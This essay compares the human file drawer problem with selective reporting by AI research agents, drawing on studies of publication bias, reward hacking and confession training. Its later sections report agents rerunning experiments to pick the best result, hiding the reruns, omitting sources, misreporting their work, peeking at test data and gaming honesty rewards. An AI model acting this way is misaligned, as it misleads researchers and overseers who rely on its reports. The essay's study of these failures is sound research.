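# Selective reporting by AI research agents: where the comparison with the human file drawer fails

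## The file drawer in human science and what it takes for granted

Selective reporting is reporting some results and leaving out others because of how they came out. Its best-known form in science is the file drawer problem, in which researchers carry out a study, find no effect, and leave the results unpublished. Journals then contain a lopsided sample of the evidence, and anyone who relies on them will think effects are larger and findings more certain than they are.

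AI research agents now write some scientific reports. An agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) with tools, which plans experiments, runs them, reads the results and writes a report with little or no human help between steps. Agents can leave results out too, but the standard account of the file drawer and its remedies come from watching human scientists. Both depend on facts about human scientists that nobody had much reason to spell out.

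### Missing studies and missing results

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named the problem. *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results* (Rosenthal, 1979) starts from the observation that, in any area of research, no one can tell how many studies people have conducted but never reported.

The argument depends on the p-value, which is the probability of getting data at least as far from "no effect" as those observed if there were no effect. Many fields call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and a null result is one that misses this threshold. A null result does not prove that the effect is zero, since a study with too few participants will often miss a real effect. The opposite mistake, a significant result where no effect exists, is called a Type I error. With a threshold of 0.05, it occurs in about one in twenty tests of a nonexistent effect.

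Rosenthal described an extreme view in which the journals contain the 5% of studies that show Type I errors, and the file drawers contain the 95% that came out nonsignificant. Every published finding in such a field would be false, and there would be nineteen unpublished studies for each one. Rosenthal used this as a worst case, then calculated how many hidden null studies it would take to cancel a published body of evidence, a number statisticians call the fail-safe N.

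Published literatures look very one-sided. *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) used language models to extract the findings of 101,475 articles published in 156 political science journals since 2010. Of the articles that use statistical methods, fewer than 2% report only null findings in the abstract, and over 90% report at least one significant result. Most tests in the discipline have low statistical power, meaning a poor chance of detecting a real effect, so null results ought to be common. Briggs and colleagues estimate that a significant result is between ten and a hundred times as likely as a null one to enter the published record. The range is wide because it depends on assumptions about power and about how many of the tested effects are real.

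That estimate combines two levels of selection, since some studies are never published and others are published with some of their results missing. A researcher who measured five outcomes may report only the two that reached significance, or may try several rules for excluding participants and keep the one that brings the p-value under 0.05. Scientists call this p-hacking, and even a little of it can mislead. If none of five independent outcomes has a real effect behind it, the chance that at least one comes out significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, but a reader who sees only that outcome will take the risk to be 5%. Briggs and colleagues also cite a 2015 study of survey experiments, which found that researchers routinely left out some of the experimental conditions they had set up.

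People disagree about whether p-hacking or the filing away of whole studies matters more. Uri Simonsohn argued on the blog Data Colada in 2016 that p-hacking is a real problem and easy to stop, while filing away whole studies is nearly impossible to stop and not a real problem. Simple arithmetic favours his view. A researcher who studies a nonexistent effect without p-hacking needs twenty complete studies, on average, to get one significant result by luck, while a p-hacker may need only one dataset. Few people can afford twenty studies, but this protection against false positives depends entirely on what a study costs.

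### Following 221 experiments to publication

Briggs and colleagues could not say whether authors or journals do the filtering, since either would produce the same pattern in published work. Telling them apart requires a list of studies drawn up before anyone knew the results. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, found such a list in the archive of Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a programme sponsored by the US National Science Foundation. Researchers propose survey experiments to TESS, in which, for example, randomly chosen respondents read differently worded questions. TESS has other scholars review the proposals, funds a minority, and pays a survey firm to run those experiments on representative samples of American adults.

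Every study on the list had therefore passed peer review before it began, TESS required enough statistical power, and nearly all the studies used the same survey firm. This makes it hard to blame poor quality for the studies that were never published.

The archive held 249 studies from 2002 to 2012. The three researchers searched for papers from these studies. When they found none, as happened with more than 100 studies, they emailed the people who had run the study to ask what had happened to it. They excluded seven studies published as book chapters and 21 whose outcome or findings they could not determine, which left 221. They then sorted the results as strong (the tests supported all or most of the hypotheses), null (the tests supported few or none) or mixed. One null result came from a study of whether people believe a factual claim more readily when it is presented as testimony, which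 typically made hardly any difference.

Franco and colleagues relied on the investigators' own descriptions for this sorting and did not reanalyse the data. In a talk that December, they explained that they did not have the original proposals, so they could not tell which hypotheses the investigators had held from the start and which they had added afterwards.

| What happened to the study | Null results | Mixed results | Strong results |
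|---|---|---|---|
| Never written up | 31 (65%) | 10 (12%) | 4 (4%) |
| Written up, not published | 7 (15%) | 32 (39%) | 31 (34%) |
| Published | 10 (21%) | 40 (49%) | 56 (62%) |
| Total | 48 | 82 | 91 |

Strong results were about 40 percentage points more likely than null ones to be published. They were also 60 points more likely to be written up, which accounts for nearly all of the gap in publication. Among the studies that were written up, 10 of the 17 with null results were published (59%), as were 56 of the 87 with strong results (64%). Franco and colleagues found no significant relationship between results and publication in this group. If researchers had written up null results as often as strong ones, and journals had still accepted 59% of them, about 56% of the null studies would have been published instead of 21%.

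This calculation rests on 17 manuscripts that researchers thought worth writing up, so the 31 unwritten studies might have fared worse with journals. The study doesn't rule out that journals are partly to blame, but it shows that most of the unpublished null results were dropped before any editor could see them.

Twenty-six authors with unwritten null results gave reasons detailed enough to classify. Fifteen had abandoned the project because they believed null results had no chance of publication, even when they found the result interesting. Nine had given the study lower priority and turned to other work. After their TESS experiments failed, the other two published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller convenience samples (participants who were easy to recruit). Readers of those two papers had no way of learning that a better test had contradicted the result.

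The fifteen were predicting how editors would respond, and they may have been too pessimistic. Editors cannot reject studies that are never submitted, yet Malhotra told Scientific American that social scientists often blame editors and reviewers for rejecting null studies.

Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2025), *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, examined TESS projects that began after the period of the first study and found that scholars still leave insignificant results unwritten, but much less often than before. An earlier working paper, Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023), *Knowledge Production Processes*, reports that 28% of funded studies without a significant main result went unwritten, against 65% of the null studies a decade before. The comparison is rough because the later survey asked investigators only whether their main hypothesis had come out significant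 and had no category for mixed results. Journals accepted 82% of the submitted papers with significant results and 81% of those without.

Results also go unreported for reasons other than being null. In *Beyond Publication Bias*, Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026) took more than 5,000 hypotheses that economists had registered in advance for 318 randomised trials, and looked for the results eight to nine years later. They found results for only 42%. Of those results, 64% were null, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that economists hide nulls and publish the rest. Where researchers explained a missing result, about half the hypotheses belonged to trials in which the intervention had failed or never happened, or in which nobody had collected the data. In these cases, no one had seen a result and suppressed it. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues also counted individual hypotheses,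 whereas Franco and colleagues classified each study by its overall finding. A registered trial may contain dozens of hypotheses, and a paper with one striking result can also report many null ones.

### The remedies

Reformers have proposed or adopted a number of remedies for human science:

- Preregistration: researchers file a dated public plan of their hypotheses and analyses before they see the results.
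- Registered reports: a journal accepts a paper on the strength of its plan, before the results exist.
- Study registries: researchers enter each study in a public list when it begins, so that outsiders can see which ones never reported.
- Outlets for null results: journals announce that they welcome sound studies that found nothing.
- Funders' rules: an agency imposes a cost on grant holders who do not write up what it paid for.
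- Fail-safe N and other statistical corrections: analysts estimate from the published studies how much the hidden ones could change the conclusion.
- Sharing of data and code: authors release both, so that others can attempt a reproduction, which means rerunning the same analysis on the same data.
- Replication: other researchers test the claim again with new data or a new implementation.

### Four things the human picture assumes

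In the emails to Franco and colleagues, researchers mostly explained how they chose to spend their limited career time. They thought a null result would not become a paper, or that another project was more likely to. *The (non-)replicability of regulatory resource depletion*, a report from a psychology laboratory whose own findings were inconsistent, describes how the same pressure leads investigators to run an experiment once, publish if it confirms their hypothesis, and otherwise move on. Repeating the experiment before publishing would take time and often produce a muddled result that is hard to publish. Outlets for null results and funders' rules are meant to change these incentives, and they assume an author who can gain or lose by them.

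The record of what a human researcher tried is also private, kept in notebooks, on laptops and in memory. Franco and colleagues had a complete list of studies, which is rare, but they still had to write to over 100 researchers to learn what had happened, and in 21 cases they couldn't find out. They could see even less of what had happened within each study. Much of the statistical work on publication bias exists because these records are private, so analysts try to infer the unpublished results from the pattern of published ones.

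The least explicit assumption is that studies take a lot of work to run. When Rosenthal and Donald Rubin applied their method in 1978 to 345 studies of how one person's expectations affect another's behaviour, they found that it would take 65,122 hidden null studies to cancel the published result. *A Generalized Publication Bias Model* (Schonemann and Scargle, 2008) quotes Rosenthal and Rubin's conclusion that file drawers holding so many studies seemed unlikely. The paper disputes their calculation, but the judgement that so many hidden studies were unlikely is a separate step, and it depends on each study having taken somebody weeks or months.

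Researchers also have more reason to write up a study that took money or effort. Franco and colleagues suggested that researchers who had worked to win TESS data should, if anything, be keener than most to publish a null result. Moniz and colleagues also surveyed researchers whom TESS had turned down and who went ahead with other data, mostly cheap online samples. Among studies without a significant main result, 41% of those done without TESS went unwritten, compared with 28% of the TESS studies. The difference could be chance (p = 0.13), and the rejected proposals may have been weaker to begin with, but it is in the direction one would expect if researchers abandon cheaper studies more readily.

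Finally, other people may repeat the work, which is part of why the file drawer is harmful. If nobody reports that a treatment failed, other laboratories will waste effort on it, and sooner or later one will get a significant result by chance and publish it. Other laboratories are also the main check on such results. The Open Science Collaboration, a large joint project to repeat published psychology experiments, found that only about 40% replicated. This kind of repetition is informative because it is done by separate people, who use their own methods and often have some interest in proving the original researchers wrong.

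### How an AI research agent gets from question to report

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an autonomous research agent if it carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. The most complete systems carry out all the stages in sequence, from forming ideas, writing code, running experiments and analysing the results to drafting a manuscript.

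Suppose someone asks an agent whether deleting repeated passages from a small language model's training text makes the model more accurate. Real systems differ in the details, but the work would go roughly like this.

1. The agent reads related papers, drafts several versions of the hypothesis and keeps one or two. The discarded ideas have no results yet, so nothing goes missing here unless the agent made quick trials to choose between them.
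2. It writes code and starts a run, which is one execution of an experiment or analysis. If the code crashes, the agent repairs it and starts again, and a crashed run has no finding to hide. A run that finishes with a disappointing number is a harder case. The agent may treat the number as a sign of a bug, change the code and never mention the earlier figure. If it does not check the pleasing numbers as hard, the surviving results will drift upwards even when every repair was a genuine one.
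3. It tries variations, such as other collections of text, other model sizes or other random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance elements). Each variation is a further run. A selection rule, the step in the system that decides which run to develop further or report, keeps some and abandons the rest. This is where the most results can drop out.
4. It reads the result files and settles on a measure of accuracy, a baseline for comparison and a set of runs to average. If it makes these choices after seeing the results on the data meant for the final test, it is engaging in post-hoc selection, which is close to what people call p-hacking.
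5. It writes the report. A language model can work from only a limited amount of text at once, so the early runs may survive as a line of summary or not at all. An omission of this sort is selective reporting only if the outcome of a run affected whether the summary kept it.
6. An automated reviewer or a person judges the manuscript. If the operator had the agent produce ten manuscripts and sends out the best, the other nine are a file drawer in Rosenthal's original sense.

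Ding and colleagues warn that a claim in such a manuscript may rest on "a result selected post hoc from many attempts". To judge the claim, a reader needs to know how many runs the agent tried before the one it reported.

Missing studies are harder to separate from missing results for AI agents than they were for TESS. A survey experiment has a grant, a sample and a fieldwork date, so its start and end are clear. An agent's fortieth run might be a new experiment, a fix to the thirty-ninth or another analysis of the same data, and all three may take the same few minutes.

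The software around the agent can, however, keep a run log, a machine record of its prompts, commands, code, outputs and result files. This log would include the runs that the report leaves out, but outsiders often cannot see it. Ding and colleagues examined 24 runnable systems and found released code for 83% of them, but the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

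## Rewards and selection rules in place of careers

The TESS researchers who did not write up their null results mostly had career reasons. An AI research agent has no publication record to build and no other project waiting. It can still report selectively because of how developers trained the model, how they built the software around it, and what the model has read.

### Training that pays for apparent success

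Developers train a language model in two broad stages. The model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt (the score is called the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more frequent. If reports that leave out weak results score higher, training will make such reports more common, whether or not the model wants anything.

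An agent can be rewarded for selective reporting whenever the grader sees less than the agent did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) points out that developers often give an agent a single reward at the end of a long task, and that a grader who cannot check all the work may reward a convincing summary of it. This does little harm on easy tasks, because doing the work is the simplest way to appear to have done it. Harder tasks require more effort to complete, but no more effort to claim as finished. In tests of six models, when an agent delegated a review that did not cover everything, it failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model.

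The term "apparent-success-seeking" for this tendency comes from *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Redwood speculates that many separate habits rewarded in training combine into a general tendency to seem successful. It does not think current models have a coherent plan to deceive.

Instructing agents to do valid work does little to prevent reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the task intended. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and had other models judge whether the agents' final solutions were reward hacking. The judges found reward hacking in 57.1% of their decisions. A prompt that stressed validity lowered the rate by about 6 percentage points on average. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24 points, while four models showed no significant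 change.

In the best direct test so far, rewarding a model only for success did not consistently make it admit fewer failures. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, used a puzzle in which a model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They ran the training 20 times, each time from the same small model, which already admitted many of its failures, and rewarded it only for solving the puzzle. The trained models solved between 34% and 49% of puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Ten admitted failure more often than the starting model did, and ten less often.

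Feng and colleagues found one way that training discourages candour. Models admit failure within failed answers, so training that makes a failed answer less likely also makes the admission less likely. Shielding the admission from this penalty raised disclosure by 19 points in a pilot with three pairs of runs. But runs still differed, and some of those differences arose by chance. In one test, the researchers saved a half-trained model and continued its training ten times, changing only the random sampling of its answers. The ten resulting models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures. This was the most extreme of eight such tests, and small experiments with two other model families showed smaller spreads.

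A developer who trains one model under such a reward could get a model anywhere in this range. A good score on research tasks is therefore weak evidence of whether the agent will report failed experiments, and a finding about how fully one model reports its results may not hold for its successor.

### A selection rule inside the software

Sometimes an agent reports selectively because someone programmed a selection rule. Whether the rule distorts the report depends on which results it uses. Machine-learning researchers divide their data into a training set, from which the program learns, a validation set for choosing between versions, and a test set, which they should use only once, at the end. If they choose a version for its high test score, that score is no longer a fair estimate of how the version will perform on new data.

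*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined the selection rules in two open-source systems that take a project from a task description to a finished paper. Agent Laboratory scores each completed run between 0 and 1 and builds on the highest-scoring one. The AI Scientist v2 compares a set of candidates and picks one. Both systems had access to the test results when making these choices.

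The researchers had the systems carry out projects on an invented task, finding the hidden rule that sorts strings of coloured shapes into two groups. Because the task was new, no model could have memorised the answers. From the logs of each project, the researchers took five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test performance. They then made a second version of each set by reversing only the test scores, so that the best candidate in training and validation had the worst test score and the worst had the best. They ran the selection ten times on each of 20 projects, which gave 200 trials per condition for each system. A rule that ignored test scores would have chosen the same candidates in both conditions.

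| Candidate's rank in training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores inverted | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

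Agent Laboratory still chose the best candidate more often than any other after the inversion, so test scores influenced its choice but didn't determine it. The AI Scientist v2 relied on them much more and chose the worst candidate in almost half the trials. One could defend some of the shift, because an excellent validation score next to a terrible test score looks like a bug, and a careful researcher might well set that candidate aside. But that wouldn't justify writing up the candidate with the poorest training and validation results just because its test score was high.

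Other results in the study suggest that the bias came from the selection rule rather than a general tendency to report flattering numbers. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system trained on the test data or deliberately reported whichever measure of accuracy made it look better. When they offered Agent Laboratory two equally valid measures, it often followed the order of the list. With one particular measure listed first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the other would have looked better.

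The scores in the second condition were artificial, so the experiment measures how the rules select results, not how much they inflate real ones. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured the inflation for programs that search automatically for a good machine-learning model. For each dataset, it compared the best test score among the candidates with the test score of the candidate that would have been chosen using the validation data. The gap grew with the computing budget, and was 0.27 percentage points of accuracy at the largest budget. A gap of that size could account for all of a quarter-point gain in accuracy, though it hardly matters for a ten-point gain.

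Both of Luo and colleagues' systems date from 2025 and ran on models that developers have since replaced several times. There seems to be no published replication on newer systems, but related evidence suggests the problem persists. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that agents in a case study named InnovationEval made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this in passing or not at all, even though their transcripts showed that they were aware of the practice. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), an agent was 2.42 times as likely to settle on an analysis when the estimate was significant. In both cases the agent itself did the selecting, so a better rule in the surrounding software would not have been enough.

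When a fixed rule causes selective reporting, developers can fix the problem simply by withholding the test results until the system has made its choice. Nobody can do this with a human scientist who has already looked at the data. Developers can also state the rule and the number of attempts, as they already do for 67% of the 24 systems in the survey by Ding and colleagues.

### Habits from a literature short of null results

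Language models learn from the published record, and agents search it again when they look for ideas, so the human file drawer might influence them even if nobody rewards selective reporting. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, defines a quantity for the distortion, the null result gap:

Δ = Pr(the literature presents a hypothesis as successful) − Pr(the hypothesis is true or replicates)

Both probabilities refer to published hypotheses. If 92% of the hypotheses in a literature were presented as successful and 36% held up, the gap would be 0.56, Chauhan's estimate for psychology. The estimates for drug discovery and cancer biology are about 0.60 and 0.35. Chauhan offers these figures as orders of magnitude, and they come from fields with unusually well-documented replication failures. They also rely on the replication rate as a measure of how many hypotheses are true, although a replication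 can fail when the effect is real.

Chauhan argues that research agents will widen the gap. A search for papers on a hypothesis tends to return those that support it, a model then writes a tidier story than the evidence allows, and an automated reviewer favors confident, novel claims. The paper gives these stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, whose product is 2.18. Chauhan assumed these values with related studies in mind, but nobody has measured them in a working agent. Multipliers above 1 always have a product above 1, so the calculation shows how large the amplification would be if the assumptions were right, not whether it occurs.

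The mechanism is plausible. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the idea that exerting self-control uses up a limited resource. An agent that retrieved only the early papers would find consistently positive results and might propose new interventions based on them, missing the large preregistered study that found little support for the effect. The agent would then pass on other people's selective reporting even though it reported its own work in full.

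There is little evidence on whether models also learn to leave out null results. The closest parallel is *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a January 2025 post from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The training documents in that study discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. Many journal articles, by contrast, report results selectively without saying so, and the models' training data will also include a good deal of criticism of p-hacking.

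*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a contrary result. Researchers set agents to work on the questions of two existing AI papers, then read the raw model outputs and all the code, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results, although seven of eleven respondents had expected the agents to p-hack or cherry-pick. Some collaborators objected that the agents had settled on a negative conclusion too early, which can also be a distortion. Two projects are too few to establish how often agents report selectively, but they show that an agent trained on years of one-sided journals doesn't necessarily hide its null results.

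### When disclosure pays

Of these causes, the reward is the one that most resembles a career, and a small calculation shows what it would take to change its effect. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose an agent has tried many runs and writes up the best. If it says nothing about the others, a reviewer accepts the report 60% of the time. If it discloses them, the reviewer accepts it 40% of the time. Count an acceptance as 1 unit of reward, let d be the chance that someone detects an undisclosed selection, and let f be the penalty when they do. The expected rewards are then

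- without disclosure: 0.6 − d × f
- with disclosure: 0.4

Disclosing failures and omitting them are equally rewarding when d × f is 0.2, and disclosure is more rewarding above that. If the penalty only cancels the value of one acceptance (f = 1), reaching 0.2 requires detecting one case in five. If only one case in fifty is detected, the penalty must equal the value of ten acceptances. The required penalty would shrink if reviewers stopped marking down reports that disclose their failures, and no penalty would be needed if acceptance rates were equal.

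Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a real training problem with the same structure. They asked small language models whether a short computer program was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and supply an input on which the program fails, which a checker could confirm, or answer "correct", which the reward paid for without any check. On a faulty program, "correct" was therefore a bluff that always earned its payment, b. An honest attempt earned a larger payment, r, but only if the example worked, which happened with probability p. The simplest prediction is that honesty survives training when

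p × r / b > 1

For one coding model p was 0.735, so the reward for a confirmed bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for the bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction in seven conditions, which also included logic problems and school mathematics. Honesty did not collapse in any run above the threshold, with collapse defined as ending with honest answers on at most 20% of the relevant items. It did collapse in most runs well below the threshold. Just under the threshold, some models recovered because training improved their honest attempts fast enough for the expected reward to overtake the bluff's. The researchers also ran a control that rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. Getting better at finding bugs did not increase the reward in this control, and honesty collapsed in every run below the threshold.

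In the illustrative example, the ratio without detection is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, and such a reward would probably train agents to stop disclosing. Raising d × f to 0.2 brings the ratio to 1. The comparison is loose, since these were small models giving one-word verdicts, but it suggests that small differences in reward can determine whether models stay honest.

Rewarding honesty much more than bluffing can lead models to report problems that don't exist. When the expected reward for reporting a bug was three times that of the bluff, the two coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy. They showed no such loss of accuracy when the ratio was two. An agent rewarded too heavily for admitting selective reporting might likewise start confessing to selection that never took place.

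### Career reform and sanctions

Outlets for null results and funders' rules try to change the same payoffs from outside, by changing what researchers expect to happen to their papers. An agent in use doesn't consider its own career in this way, and a new journal policy won't change the model. The policy can still affect the people who decide which reports to submit, whose incentives are a separate matter, and it can affect the agent if developers build it into the reward or the automated reviewer. A developer could, in an afternoon, instruct that reviewer to score a sound null result as highly as a positive one, which would be the closest equivalent to a null-results journal.

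Sanctions have a similar problem. A retraction can damage a scientist's reputation for years and warn colleagues. A deployed model normally stays the same from one run to the next, so a retraction will not deter it unless someone trains the model on the case or changes the agent's instructions. Punishing the operator may still work, since the operator has interests that a sanction can harm.

During training, though, a penalty can be far more reliable than any a university could impose, because the developer has the run log and can check every report against it. If the check caught 90% of undisclosed selections, a penalty of 0.22 would be enough in the illustrative example. Luo and colleagues found that an automated auditor did better with logs and code than with the paper alone.

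A penalty for detected selection rewards undetected selection as well as honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes attempts to avoid this problem. The company tries not to train on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, because doing so could teach the model to hide its reasoning. A review found that some runs had accidentally trained on it. Anthropic also modified one of its monitors for use in training so that the model would have no incentive to evade it.

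### Rewarding candour

A developer can also add a reward for disclosure. This is the clearest advantage over career reform, because funders cannot change what a scientist finds rewarding. Feng and colleagues found that such a reward can increase or restore admissions of failure as long as the model still produces some. The reward has to be introduced before the admissions disappear, because after that there is nothing to reinforce. They also tried a penalty that kept the model close to its starting behaviour on failed answers, without rewarding disclosure directly. It roughly halved the spread between training runs but reduced the smaller models' accuracy somewhat.

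The grader still has to distinguish candid reports from those that only look candid. In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of training on its model Mythos Preview, partly because the model kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding disclaimers and caveats. A research agent could similarly list many generic limitations without mentioning the 39 runs that failed. A reward for reporting the correct number of runs, checked against the log, would be harder to satisfy with padding. During a later freeze, Anthropic also flagged over 10% of the training environments in its production mix for faults that included reward hacking and broken tasks. The company wrote in September that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

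OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a second output, the confession, which the model writes after its main answer. In it, the model lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertain judgements. A separate reward scores the confession for honesty alone and has no effect on the reward for the main answer. Unlike in the earlier example, a model that cheated can therefore admit it without losing the reward it got by cheating, and can earn more by doing so.

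OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The share of misbehaviour that it failed to confess must be higher, because the 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If it had misbehaved in a quarter of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in about one in six of those.

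A model could also game the confession reward, but *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty will usually be the easier way to earn it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating then has the higher expected reward in the main answer. In the confession, the model can show how it cheated, and if the grader accepts that more than half the time, confessing has a higher expected reward than trying to deceive the grader again.

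OpenAI tested this with a deliberately weak grader that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool it by writing false word counts after its sentences, and the grader's judgements of the main answers got worse. The same grader scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures. The result supports the argument in cases where cheating is easy to demonstrate. It may carry over less well to research, where the fault is often an omission and the agent had some excuse for discarding each run.

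Most failures to confess came from confusion, when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. An agent that dismissed a disappointing run as a bug might sincerely report that it had left nothing out. Barak and colleagues also note that a model's confessions may be honest on the questions people ask but not on those nobody thought to ask. In a newer version of the training, confessions improved on most tests but seemed to get worse on one for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), where the model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say why.

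OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it, and the experiments were small. Somebody would also have to publish a research agent's confession along with the paper. Among other methods, *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains the honest reporter as an add-on to the model that stays switched off during ordinary work, so that honesty training cannot affect how the model does its main task.

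### Rewarding valid tests

A reward can also target the analysis that comes before the report. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose a statistical test, run it and report the p-value. The 8,642 training tasks used simulated data, so the researchers could calculate the right answer to each. Some of the simulated effects were zero. Nine tenths of the reward depended on how close the reported p-value was to the correct one, and the rest on whether the agent drew the right conclusion about significance.

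A correct null result therefore earns an agent as much as a correct significant one, whereas journals have rarely rewarded human researchers equally for the two. Suppose the correct p-value is 0.20. On the paper's scale, an agent that reports 0.20 scores 1, while an agent that finds and reports an analysis giving 0.04 scores about 0.42.

Miao and colleagues tested the agents on 425 tasks, mostly from published research in economics and biology, and counted an answer as correct if its conclusion and approximate p-value were both right. On the harder tasks, training raised the smaller agent's score from 13.2% to 30.6% and the larger agent's from 23.7% to 33.0%. GPT-5.4 scored 30.5% on the same tasks.

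Each task contained a single hypothesis, and neither the reward nor the benchmark covered corrections for multiple tests. An agent could learn to carry out each test properly and still run twenty tests on effects that do not exist, then report only the one with a p-value below 0.05.

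## What agents leave out of their reports

Something close to this happened in InnovationEval, a test that the research organisation Epoch AI published in October 2026. The test measured whether agents could invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent human paper. In that technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how two agents that had never seen the SDPO paper tried to beat a strong existing baseline. One ran on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and the other on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor and no internet access.

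### Picking the best of many reruns

Neither agent found anything comparable to SDPO. When they struggled to make progress, they began doing near-identical reruns and submitted the best result for each dataset. Repeated runs of one method differ a little by chance, so the best of many can look like an improvement even if the method does nothing. Both agents recognised this, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns in passing, and only for some of the measures, while Sol's did not mention them.

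Most of the claimed gains disappeared once Epoch AI corrected for the selection. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar running times and counted only the part of the method that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%.

The agents also left out where their ideas came from and how little those ideas contributed. Both write-ups explained in detail mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier methods that the models' reasoning shows they had drawn on. Epoch AI later gave the task to GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score with a method it derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO when describing the method, though it had searched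 the starting code for that name.

Owen and Bye note that the first two write-ups were not directly untrue, and they could not tell whether the agents were cheating, confused or just incoherent. Either way, a reader with only Sol's write-up would see one method and one set of scores, with no hint of the other runs. This is one of the clearest documented cases of selective reporting by agents. However, it comes from a single task that the agents were failing at, and an agent whose method works has less to gain from searching through runs for a good score.

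### Papers that do not match the work

A much larger test found that agents' papers often misdescribe the work behind them. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues asked ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to 15 papers in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. Nine agents attempted all 15, and each submitted a paper with its code and logs. They had no time limit, and their instructions set rules of conduct, including that every number in the paper must trace to an entry in the logs.

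GPT-6 Astra, acting as an automated judge, graded each submission four times against a list of integrity criteria. Only 21 of the 135 submissions met all of them. Astra itself wrote 11 of these, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four. The other six agents wrote none. Meeting every criterion is a strict standard, but none of those six agents' 90 papers met even nine tenths of the criteria.

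| Problem recorded by the judge | Submissions affected (of 135) |
|---|---|
| The paper and the code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent did not complete | 68 |
| The agent used held-out test data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports baseline results | 15 |
| The agent typed in results and presented them as computed | 2 |

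Many submissions had several of these problems. Few of the entries describe a file drawer, in which completed experiments go unreported. A paper that reports an experiment nobody ran, for example, adds a result rather than omitting one.

*Beyond fabrication* counted how often each type of criterion failed across all 540 of the judge's gradings. Criteria that compared the paper with the code failed 52% of the time, those on whether numbers could be traced failed 38% of the time, and those on whether the agent had disclosed what it held fixed failed 32% of the time. Criteria about selective reporting failed only 5% of the time. The typical discrepancy was small. For example, one paper reported 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten random seeds when the agent had run nine.

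The 5% figure may be too low. A judge can notice a missing result only if something in the files shows it existed, and Lee and colleagues report that 128 of the 135 submissions had inadequate files or records. The instructions called for, among other things, a dated plan written before the evaluation, training logs for each seed, and a record of attempted work. Epoch AI, by contrast, had the transcripts in which the agents discussed their reruns.

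The pass rate also depends on the judge. The four gradings of each submission usually agreed, but GPT-6 Astra did all four, so this shows only that it was consistent with itself. In *Beyond fabrication*, Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 of the submissions and passed 12 on integrity, whereas Astra had passed six. Both judges found the OpenAI agents' papers the cleanest by a wide margin, which is reassuring because Astra is an OpenAI model and might have favored them. The ranking of the companies is therefore better supported than the figure of 21 passes out of 135.

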